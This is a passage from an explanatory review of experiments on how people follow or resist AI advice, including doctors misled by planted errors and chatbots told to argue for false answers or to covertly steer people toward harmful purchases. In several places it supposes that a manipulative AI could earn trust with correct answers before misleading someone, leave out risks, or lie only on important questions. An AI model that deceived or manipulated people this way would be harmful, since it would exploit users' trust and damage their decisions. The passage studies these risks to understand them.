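A chatbot also gives reasons, which the numerical hints in these experiments lacked. If people discount advice partly because they can't see the thinking behind it, as Yaniv proposed, a chatbot's explanations should make them discount it less. People do seem to notice when the reasons are poor. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice if it came with a bad justification. This kind of selectivity depends on how good the argument sounds.

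Nearly all of these figures come from a single encounter, but people return to chatbots day after day. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship questions with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than giving it personal information about the user did. If people's view of an adviser depends this much on familiarity, the weight they give its advice at first may soon change.

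Conversation also gives people more control, because they can question an answer or ask for a different one. Fu and Hanaki's review describes experiments in which people relied more on an algorithm when they could adjust its advice slightly. In a 2024 study by Tse and colleagues, more freedom over the final decision led people to rely too much on an algorithm, even one that performed poorly. A user who has persuaded a chatbot to soften its recommendation may feel that they have checked the advice without having verified it.

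## Do people reject AI advice when it is wrong?

People reject wrong AI advice somewhat more often than correct advice, but they still follow a lot of it. In one large experiment, people who consulted a chatbot followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Dermatologists who had already reached a correct answer resisted wrong advice more often, keeping their answer about two thirds of the time when an AI contradicted it. People are probably better at resisting wrong advice when they form an opinion before seeing the AI's, though the evidence for this is indirect.

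### Acting on false alarms and missing silent failures

Automation bias, which researchers first described in aviation, means accepting an automated system's output without checking it enough. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on wrong output, like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it, like a radiologist who overlooks a tumor that the software didn't mark.

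In a 1999 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, some participants did a simulated flight task with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was highly but not perfectly reliable. When it failed to point out an event, these participants were more likely to miss it than people who monitored the gauges without a computer. Participants also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted both their training and gauges that were always accurate.

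In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed such studies from aviation, medicine and the military. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) reports that they explained both over-reliance on automation and the failure to verify its output as problems of attention. On this view, people with a dependable aid turn their attention to other tasks, which is usually a good use of their time.

Discounting can reduce commission errors but not omission errors, because people can't discount a warning they never received. For example, if someone asks a chatbot to list the risks in a contract and it names four of the five, they can doubt all four and still miss the fifth. A manipulative AI could therefore get around discounting by leaving things out. The recent experiments with chatbots mostly test commission errors, so they provide little evidence about omission errors.

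### Wrong advice to doctors

Much of the recent evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The researchers made the first ten correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

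Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The correct suggestions presumably helped, so the drop from what the radiologists would have managed alone is probably smaller. Still, the effect was large after only ten correct suggestions, and a misaligned AI could easily give that many to earn trust before misleading someone.

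Even doctors trained in how chatbots fail can still be misled by wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after completing a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult them, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

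The physicians who got flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors did not worsen performance on the other three, the adjusted gaps in the affected cases were about 28 and 37 points.

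The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed recommendations were worse than none. It also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. A simulated diagnosis study of 223 healthcare professionals did include an unaided baseline. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to significantly below that baseline.

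Other studies measure how often people abandon a right answer after seeing wrong AI advice, and the rate depends heavily on the choice of denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with a real AI system. In 7% of the AI-aided estimates, the AI's figure was wrong and the expert switched from a right answer to a wrong one. They cite an earlier review that found rates of 6 to 11% in other medical specialties.

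That 7% is a share of all AI-aided estimates, including many where the AI was right or the pathologist had been wrong to begin with. It may also include some changes that the AI didn't cause. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of a 25% threshold, and someone who judges the same borderline image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes give estimates on different sides of that threshold even without AI advice.

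In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the answer of a language model that cited medical sources, and they could then change their own. In 48 cases the physician was right and the AI was wrong, and physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of them, or 35%. Those 17 cases are only 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but the 35% figure is more useful because it counts only the cases where the AI could have misled someone.

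Physicians who started out wrong switched to the AI's correct answer 64% of the time. That rate was 29 percentage points higher than the rate at which they gave in to bad advice, so they were selective. Overall, the AI helped far more than it hurt, and accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

Most of the failures occurred when a citation seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. Physicians kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 of these cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that no citation supported the AI. They also accepted correct advice more often when a citation seemed to support it (77%, compared with 34%). The citations were a useful signal, since the AI was right on 93% of the questions where at least one citation supported its answer and on 66% of the others. But an AI trying to mislead a doctor would presumably choose citations that seemed to support its wrong answer.

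The numbers behind this contrast are small, and the physicians themselves judged the citations. A physician whom the AI had already persuaded may have rated its sources generously, despite being told to judge the sources separately from the answer.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how people use a chatbot that is secretly unreliable. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people each tried to solve seven problems from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each problem has an intuitive but wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

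Participants could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey as much or as little as they liked, and they were free to ignore its advice. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each problem, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot, which they opened on a little over half of the problems. When they opened it, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People working alone solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, and people who faced more wrong answers weren't reliably less confident.

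When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time in Shaw and Nave's first experiment and 73.2% of the time across all three. The pooled figure includes a group given money and feedback to keep it alert. Across all three experiments, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the problem 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the problem wrong 7.1% of the time.

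Many people who could use the chatbot never asked it, so neither figure means that a wrong chatbot misleads three quarters of those with access. In the first experiment, people with access opened the chatbot and followed its advice on about 42% of the problems where it was wrong.

People can follow a wrong answer without being misled by it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that simple measures of reliance count people who already agreed with the AI. This matters a lot here, because the chatbot's wrong answers were ones people often give unaided. The effect on accuracy allows a rough correction. When the chatbot was wrong, it lowered accuracy by 14.3 points, but people opened it on only 52.8% of those problems. If it affected only the people who opened it, it turned a right answer into a wrong one on about 27 of every 100 problems where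 they opened it. They followed it on about 53 more of every 100, but would probably have been wrong on most of those anyway.

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. In the third, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each answer whether it was correct. The table shows how often people who opened the chatbot followed its advice.

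| Experiment and condition | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 92.7% | 79.8% | 13 points |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 6 points |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% | −5 points |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 8 points |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 35 points |

Under time pressure, people followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, but the difference from the group without a time limit could be due to chance. The effect on accuracy is clearer. Without the chatbot, people solved a single problem 46.9% of the time with no time limit and 32.6% of the time with a 30-second limit. People under time pressure who used the chatbot at least twice did better than both of these groups when it was right (71.3%) and much worse when it was wrong (12.1%).

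The most encouraging result came from giving people incentives and feedback. They rejected more than twice as many wrong answers (42.3%, compared with 20.0%) and accepted slightly more right ones, so they became more selective, not just more suspicious. Still, they solved only 45.5% of the problems when the chatbot was wrong, while 64.2% of people with the same incentives solved the one problem given without the chatbot. Because people received the incentives and feedback together, the experiment can't show which helped. The feedback also came within seconds, which rarely happens outside a laboratory.

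In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), varying how an AI broke down and explained its advice changed how often participants followed it, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. They overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials (20.8% where it was right and 9.7% where it was wrong), so about 68% of their overrides were mistakes. They may still have rejected wrong advice at a higher rate than right advice, which would be the case if more than 68% of the advice was right.

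Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", and count every wrong answer that people followed as a case of it. This seems too broad, because each answer came with an explanation, and someone who considered the explanation and found it convincing did not adopt the answer uncritically. People who trusted AI more followed wrong answers more often, and in the first experiment people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. Both patterns are consistent with people not checking the answers, but also with people checking them and missing the errors.

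### A chatbot that was nearly always wrong

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines whether people with access to AI still admit ignorance. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in an Italian cartoon, and always let them decline to answer. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, because language models tend to invent answers to such questions. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

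In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions. When they could consult the AI, they declined 6% and 3%. The next three experiments also varied the stakes. Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
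|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth (AI answer always shown), no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth (AI answer always shown), stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Without stakes, people with AI answered correctly about a third as often as people without it (9.2% compared with 27.5%, pooling the three experiments). They were also far more confident in the one experiment that measured confidence (75.9 compared with 29.6 on a scale of 0 to 100).

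Without stakes, the fall in "I don't know" answers is less worrying than it looks, because a wrong guess cost nothing. Someone with no idea about the turtle might as well repeat what the AI said. With stakes, answering makes money on average only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Going by the averages from the third experiment, people without AI lost about 8 cents over the six questions and people with AI lost about 38 cents.

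The stakes made people more careful. In the third and fourth experiments they consulted the AI less often, and in all three their accuracy with AI rose by 5 to 7 points. (One sentence in the paper says that incentives helped only when AI was unavailable in the last experiment, but the numbers show the reverse.) This resembles the result with incentives in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, though here nobody got feedback. It contrasts with the British trial of personal advice, in which people who faced higher stakes were not clearly warier of the chatbot. Losing money for each wrong answer may be a clearer reminder to be careful than the seriousness of a health or career problem.

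The experiments show how people respond when an AI is wrong on these questions, not how often AI is wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest question, about the vehicle a character drives, but often answered the others correctly.

### Asking before forming an opinion

Marcoccia and colleagues remark that their participants did the opposite of what research on egocentric discounting predicts. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because people in judge-adviser experiments answer before they see any advice, while participants in the film and reasoning experiments could open the chatbot before answering. Those who did had no initial answer to weigh the advice against, so their weight of advice is undefined.

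By the formula for the best weight, D/(D + A), people should also discount advice only a little in this situation. D, the variance of the decision-maker's errors, is very large for someone who has no idea of the answer. If their typical error would be five times the adviser's, the best weight is 25/26, or 0.96. A person who knows nothing about the turtle should accept the AI's answer about its color, unless they have some reason to think the AI is guessing too.

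But many people who consulted the AI knew something about the question or could have worked out the answer. Without AI, people correctly answered more than a quarter of the film questions and nearly half of the reasoning problems. By asking the AI first, they acted as if they knew less than they did, which is the reverse of egocentric discounting.

A rough comparison suggests that people resist wrong AI advice better when they have already reached their own answer. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chatbot would have solved about 46 of every 100 problems without it, if they were as able as those who worked alone. By the earlier calculation, wrong advice led them to a wrong answer on about 27 of those 46, so they held on to the right answer about 41% of the time. The dermatologists studied by Chanda and colleagues, who had committed to an answer first, held on to it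 65% of the time. But they were also experts working in their own field, which could easily explain the whole difference.

Research on advice from humans is mixed. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel found that people discounted advice less when they had not formed their own estimate, but Wang and Du report that discounting persists even then.

Whether physicians saw AI advice before or after answering made little difference to their overall scores in a trial with a mostly accurate AI. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 US physicians diagnosed written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. Some saw its analysis before giving their own and scored 85%. The others first answered using only conventional resources and scored 75%, then saw the AI's analysis and scored 82%. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. But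 the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for patients.

This is what we would expect if people defend answers they have already given, since keeping an answer that the AI disagrees with is usually a mistake when the AI scored 87% by itself. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors in the AI's analysis, so their trial can't show whether answering first protects people from wrong advice. Settling that would require a trial that varied both when people saw the advice and how accurate it was.

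The trial did reveal a problem with answering first. Physicians who did so gave the AI their own answers along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician went first, but only 3% of the time when the AI went first. The physicians' answers seem to have influenced the AI. A person who wants an independent second opinion should therefore form their own view first but not tell it to the chatbot.

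### When deferring to the AI is reasonable

Following an AI without checking each answer can be sensible if the AI is usually right. Shaw and Nave write that deferring to a statistically superior system may even be optimal. Marcoccia and colleagues used a model that was nearly always wrong because, with a good model, they could not have distinguished sensible delegation from blind trust.

The participants in these experiments had no warning that the chatbot was unreliable. Most had presumably used chatbots that got simple arithmetic right, so they had good reason to expect correct answers. Those who got no feedback could discover the errors only by checking the answers themselves. Given what they knew, many of the participants who accepted wrong answers acted reasonably.

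Even the chatbot that was wrong half the time helped slightly on average. People with access to it solved 71.0% of the problems when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, or about 51% overall, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way whatever its error rate, access would improve accuracy as long as the chatbot was wrong less than about 64% of the time, and people would solve about 69% of the problems with a chatbot that was wrong 5% of the time.

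Those averages treat all mistakes as equally important, but an AI could mislead people only when it mattered. Deferring to an AI can also be a good policy overall but a poor one for the cases people review, since high average accuracy is no reason to trust it on cases selected because it might be wrong. Some systems select cases this way, letting an AI handle the high-confidence cases and passing the doubtful ones to a person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 such low-confidence questions. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, seeing them gave no meaningful benefit, and people adopted its wrong answers more often than not.

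An AI set to be wrong half the time is a good test of whether people notice errors they could have caught. The reasoning problems suit this test because anyone who adds the prices of the bat and the ball can see that 10 cents is wrong. Most people who received a wrong answer like this either didn't check it or didn't check it properly.

An experiment in which half of the AI's answers are wrong is a poor test of whether people check often enough, because it makes not checking look far more careless than it would be with a reliable system. If checking an answer takes a minute and half the answers are wrong, people spend an average of two minutes checking for each error they catch. If one in a hundred is wrong, they spend 100 minutes, which is too long for a recipe but may be well worth it for a drug dose.

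Such an experiment also can't show how many errors people would catch if errors were rare. Research on automation suggests that they would catch fewer, because people scrutinize an aid less as they come to trust it. They might instead catch more, because a wrong answer from a normally reliable system would stand out. If they do catch fewer, the 80% rate at which people followed wrong answers underestimates how often they would follow the occasional error of a very good system.

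## How well do people resist an AI that sets out to mislead them?

People resist a misleading AI fairly well when they are already sure of the right answer and have just learned that the AI's earlier advice was wrong. Otherwise, it often persuades them. In one experiment, a chatbot argued for the wrong answer to four questions in a row, and participants were not told that those answers were wrong. On the fifth question, it persuaded 89% of them to abandon their own answer. That effect is near the top of the range, and larger studies on money, health and politics have found smaller effects, or in a few cases none.

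Besides giving a wrong answer, the chatbots in these experiments argue for one side and can reply to objections and invent evidence.

### A record of good or bad advice

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on how an adviser's record affects how persuasive it is. In the first, 123 students at an American university answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether the Earth or a billiard ball is smoother for its size. The students got 49% right, about what random guessing would give.

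Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as it could and was allowed to say false things. The students knew only that they were talking to "an advisor" that might not always be correct. On the first four questions, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each chat, which lasted little more than a minute on average, students gave a final answer and then saw the correct one. On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the student's initial answer and was right about half the time.

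The adviser succeeded if the student ended up choosing its answer. Some students would have switched anyway, so the researchers estimated a chance rate from each student's confidence, assuming that someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone who was certain never would. The chance rate for the fifth question was 40%, because it was one the student had felt least sure about.

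The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never learned the correct answers. The third randomly assigned 420 students to get feedback or not, and made the adviser's task harder. The last question in that experiment was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the adviser persuaded students on the last question in a chat.

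| Experiment | Students | Adviser had been always right | Half right | Always wrong | Chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: unsure students, feedback | 123 | 95% | 80% | 61% | 40% |
| Second: unsure students, no feedback | 128 | 90% | 88% | 89% | about 39% |
| Third: confident and correct students, feedback | 106 | 67% | – | 21% | 2.8% |
| Third: confident and correct students, no feedback | 97 | 38% | – | 48% | 2.8% |

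With feedback, students were much less swayed by an adviser that had misled them. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The other students in the third experiment got a one-line hint instead of a chat, which named an answer without giving reasons. Hints persuaded students on the last question 17% of the time and chats 42%, so most of the adviser's influence came from its arguments.

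Switching to the adviser's answer was often more reasonable than it looks. On the scale used to calculate the chance rate, a student who is 21% confident, the average for the last question in the first experiment, has about a 60% chance of being right. It makes sense for that student to switch if they expect the adviser to be right more often than that. Students in the third experiment were much more confident, but confidence was a poor guide to accuracy on these questions. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, and an honest adviser would have corrected many of them.

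That defense doesn't apply to the 61% in the first experiment. Those students had just seen the adviser argue for the wrong answer four times out of four. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can pick the other answer. Most of the students still took this adviser's answer, even though they rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7.

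### What a good record does for a later lie

These experiments also tested whether an AI can build trust with honest answers and then exploit it. In the first experiment, after giving four right answers, the adviser argued for a false one with 24 of the students and persuaded them 96% of the time. In the third experiment, it persuaded two thirds of the students who had seen it give four right answers to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

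The chatbot with a perfect record on the first four questions misled students on the fifth 67% of the time when feedback had confirmed that record, and 38% of the time when it hadn't. The groups had only about fifty students each, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but the reason for it seems clear. Students who got feedback had learned that the chatbot was right on all four questions and that their own confident first answers were wrong on two of them, so it was sensible to trust it on the fifth. Feedback therefore protects people from an AI that misleads them all the time, but it can make them more vulnerable to one that misleads them only when it matters.

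The fourth experiment tested whether an adviser has to earn trust. Jones and colleagues recruited 386 American adults online, and 263 of them received advice from either GPT-5 or another participant whom the researchers had also assigned a side. All 263 got feedback. They had been about 90% confident in their answers to the last question, so by the same formula only about 5% would have switched by chance.

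| Adviser | First question | Last question, after a perfect record | Last question, after a half-right record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 90% | 55% |
| Another person | 50% | 51% | 45% |

(All figures are for questions where the adviser disagreed with the participant.)

GPT-5 had most of its influence from the start. The rise in its success rate from 83% to 90% was not statistically significant, but the comparison is slightly unfair because advisers argued for the truth more often on the first question than on the last. With a fairer baseline, a perfect record raised the AI's success rate from 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), though the result weakened to p = 0.098 when the researchers used all the first questions and adjusted for whether the adviser was arguing for the truth. Jones and colleagues conclude that people's trust in these systems starts high and is lost rather than gained. If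 so, a manipulative AI would only need to avoid being caught to keep that trust.

A perfect record did not reliably make human advisers more persuasive. Over all five questions, including those where the adviser agreed with the participant, people ended up with the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65%. The human advisers were probably a weak comparison. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's, and many knew little about the subject. Even when defending the right answer, they said something false in 35% of chats, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One explained that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Participants may have seen from the feedback that such an adviser was right, but concluded from the explanation that it was luck.

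### Where people held their ground

Confidence was the most consistent source of resistance. In all four experiments, people who were surer of their initial answers were less swayed by advice. Confidence also made people more selective about which advice they followed, which is more useful than stubbornness alone.

To measure selectivity, the researchers pooled 677 chats in which the AI disagreed with the participant, who could not tell from its record whether it was now telling the truth. The AI won 81% of these chats when it argued for the true answer and 71% when it argued for the false one, a selectivity of only 10 points. The gap depended heavily on the participant's confidence. In the fitted model, an AI arguing for a false answer would win 82% of the time against someone who was 50% confident in the right answer, and 60% against someone who was 90% confident. For people who started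 with the wrong answer, the same increase in confidence would lower the AI's success rate only from 83% to 77%.

People also recognized some false claims before the adviser had a track record. On the first question in the first two experiments, the adviser won 84% of disagreements when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. In the third experiment, the figures for students who chatted without feedback were 65% and 59%, a difference that could be chance. When the adviser gave hints without reasons, correct hints were no more persuasive than incorrect ones, so people were apparently helped by hearing a false answer defended badly.

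People seemed more resistant than they were, partly because the AI advisers didn't always keep lying. The advisers conceded in 8% of the chats where they had a false answer to defend, but in only one of 1,467 where they had a true one. Some false answers were very hard to defend. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. GPT-4.5 was supposed to argue for day 5, but admitted in 54% of those chats that the answer was day 9. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 chats, although the researchers had by then dropped the sourdough question and some others that often led to concessions.

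Human advisers had more trouble than GPT-5 defending false answers. In the fourth experiment, human advisers won the last question 65% of the time with a true answer and 33% with a false one, while GPT-5 won 78% and 63%. They did worst with false answers they had themselves thought were false, winning only 26% of the time. If people's defenses work partly because human liars give themselves away, those defenses may work less well against AI. This is only a possibility, because the gap between true and false answers was not significantly larger for human advisers than for GPT-5.

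Students who described themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were more accurate to begin with but no harder to mislead. Students who scored higher on a questionnaire about enjoying effortful thinking resisted somewhat better, by about four percentage points per standard deviation.

More worryingly, people could resist an adviser's false claims without becoming warier of the adviser. In the third experiment, students who got no feedback accepted 81% of the true answers that contradicted their own over the first four questions, but only 48% of the false ones. On the fifth question, however, the adviser that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right. Jones and colleagues suggest that students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to decide that the adviser was unreliable. In ordinary life, where authoritative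 feedback is rare, a manipulative AI could repeatedly fail to persuade someone and lose little of their trust.

### Error or intent

Students could tell that the adviser was often wrong, but not that it was working against them. After the chats, they rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were honest mistakes, and that somebody had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. In the first experiment, students whose adviser had always been wrong gave the two explanations almost equal ratings, 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. The ratings were just as close in the other two groups.

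It's hard to see how they could have done better, because a lie and an honest mistake can look the same in a chat. A sensible user deals with honest mistakes by checking the adviser on topics where it tends to fail and trusting it elsewhere. That policy fails against an adviser that lies only when the question is important. People who have used chatbots for a while have seen many honest mistakes, so they will tend to take a lie for another one.

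### How far these results generalize

Several features of these experiments made persuasion easy. Three of the four used students, who earned nothing for a correct answer and had little reason to care about questions on things like billiard balls. The researchers chose questions that mislead intuition, and on the last question the adviser always disagreed with the participants, so their beliefs had a lot of room to move. The researchers measured beliefs straight after the chat, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. Five short chats in one sitting are also a poor substitute for months of using the same assistant.

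Paying people for correct answers may make them harder to mislead. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Most of them took a quiz of ten two-choice questions, with a reward for accuracy. Some took it alone, while the rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and quiz takers knew that the input "may or may not be helpful".

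Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was truthful and 45.7% when it was deceptive. With human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. The gaps between truthful and deceptive advice make people look more selective than they were, because many would have chosen the right answer anyway. Someone who would get 70% right alone and ignores every message will still "follow" 70% of the truthful advice and 30% of the deceptive advice. Averaging the two rates removes this problem, because the average would be 50% if the advice had no effect. By that measure, Claude moved people about 17 points toward its assigned answer, and human persuaders moved them about 10.

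Claude's influence also declined over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' did not. This fits the idea that people begin with high trust in AI and lose it. The size of the effect is a useful check on Jones and colleagues' findings, since Claude's deceptive advice still failed more often than it succeeded among people who had money at stake and reason to expect some bad advice.

### Covert steering in purchases and personal problems

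Quiz questions also differ from what people actually ask chatbots about. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three everyday decisions each. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, for a person with a stated budget and needs. Others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the product decisions, for example, one harmful option was a suspiciously cheap, pre-order-only item with few or no reviews.

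Participants rated the options, talked for at least ten turns with an assistant running on GPT-4o, and then rated the options again. One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a hidden goal of steering the person toward a particular harmful option. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation techniques, such as guilt-tripping and false urgency. All three had information about the participant's personality.

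| Change after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial, toward a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial, toward the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional, toward a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional, toward the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two financial figures, but the results section and the supplementary table agree on the ones here.)

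The hidden goal raised the rate of harmful changes by about 30 percentage points compared with the neutral assistant in both kinds of decision. The comparison matters because more than a quarter of the financial decisions got worse even with an assistant that was trying to help. Some of the harmful changes were from one harmful option to another, which didn't leave the person obviously worse off.

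Participants had only weak preferences in these decisions. They were choosing for an imaginary person among unfamiliar products, and before the conversation they rated the best product only slightly above the one the assistant would later push (about 6.4 against 5.7 out of 10). They might resist more if they had researched the products and were spending their own money. But people often consult a chatbot precisely when their preferences are weak.

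Few participants seem to have noticed. At least three quarters of every group called the assistant helpful. When asked for their overall impressions, 13% of those who discussed purchases with the second version and 29% of those who did so with the third mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. More people may have had suspicions without writing them down. But people who discussed purchases with the third version moved toward harmful options about as often as those who used the second, so their greater suspicion did not visibly protect them as a group.

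### Large studies and smaller effects

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, is the largest of these manipulation studies. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two food supplements. In one condition, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In another, it had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was not supposed to deceive anyone or invent facts. A control group read cards slanted toward one side.

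The results varied widely by topic. On investments, both versions of the AI were better than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences, reversing them, and getting people to stake part of a bonus on their choice. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition, but didn't significantly increase donations. The effects were weakest on health. The version with manipulative instructions reversed more preferences than the cards did, and the version without them was worse than the cards at strengthening preferences. Neither version made people significantly more willing to spend part of their bonus on the supplement or to consult a health adviser.

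These weak and negative results don't show that people resisted manipulation. The control group also received one-sided information, so a null result means only that a conversation with the AI worked no better than a slanted leaflet. In the health study the leaflet was unusually effective, perhaps because it looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in caution on health may have made it duller and less persuasive.

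More manipulation did not reliably produce more influence. In the policy conversations, the AI used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to and in 8.8% when it wasn't, yet the two versions changed people's minds about equally often. Appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less persuasion, while maligning other people and trying to make people doubt their surroundings correlated with more. These are only correlations, but they suggest that someone who watches for emotional pressure could miss most of what changes people's minds.

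Much of an AI's persuasive power may come from a steady supply of apparent facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about and then discuss it with an AI that argued for or against it. In the first of four experiments, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief in the theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued in favor, and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and classed about 91% as false, so on average people resisted being misled no more than being corrected. They were more selective in the largest changes, where the AI moved 16% of people by 40 points or more when it argued against a theory, and 7% when it argued for one.

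Two other findings from these experiments are more reassuring. People didn't cling to the AI's false claims. After a second conversation corrected those claims, belief in the theory fell to 5.8 points below where it had started. People were also reluctant to repeat what the AI told them. In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, the share willing to post in favor of their theory rose by at most 9 points after the AI promoted it, and none of the increases was statistically significant. That share fell by 24 points after the AI argued against the theory. People may guard their reputations more carefully than their private beliefs, which would slow the spread of a falsehood but wouldn't protect someone who acts on it privately.

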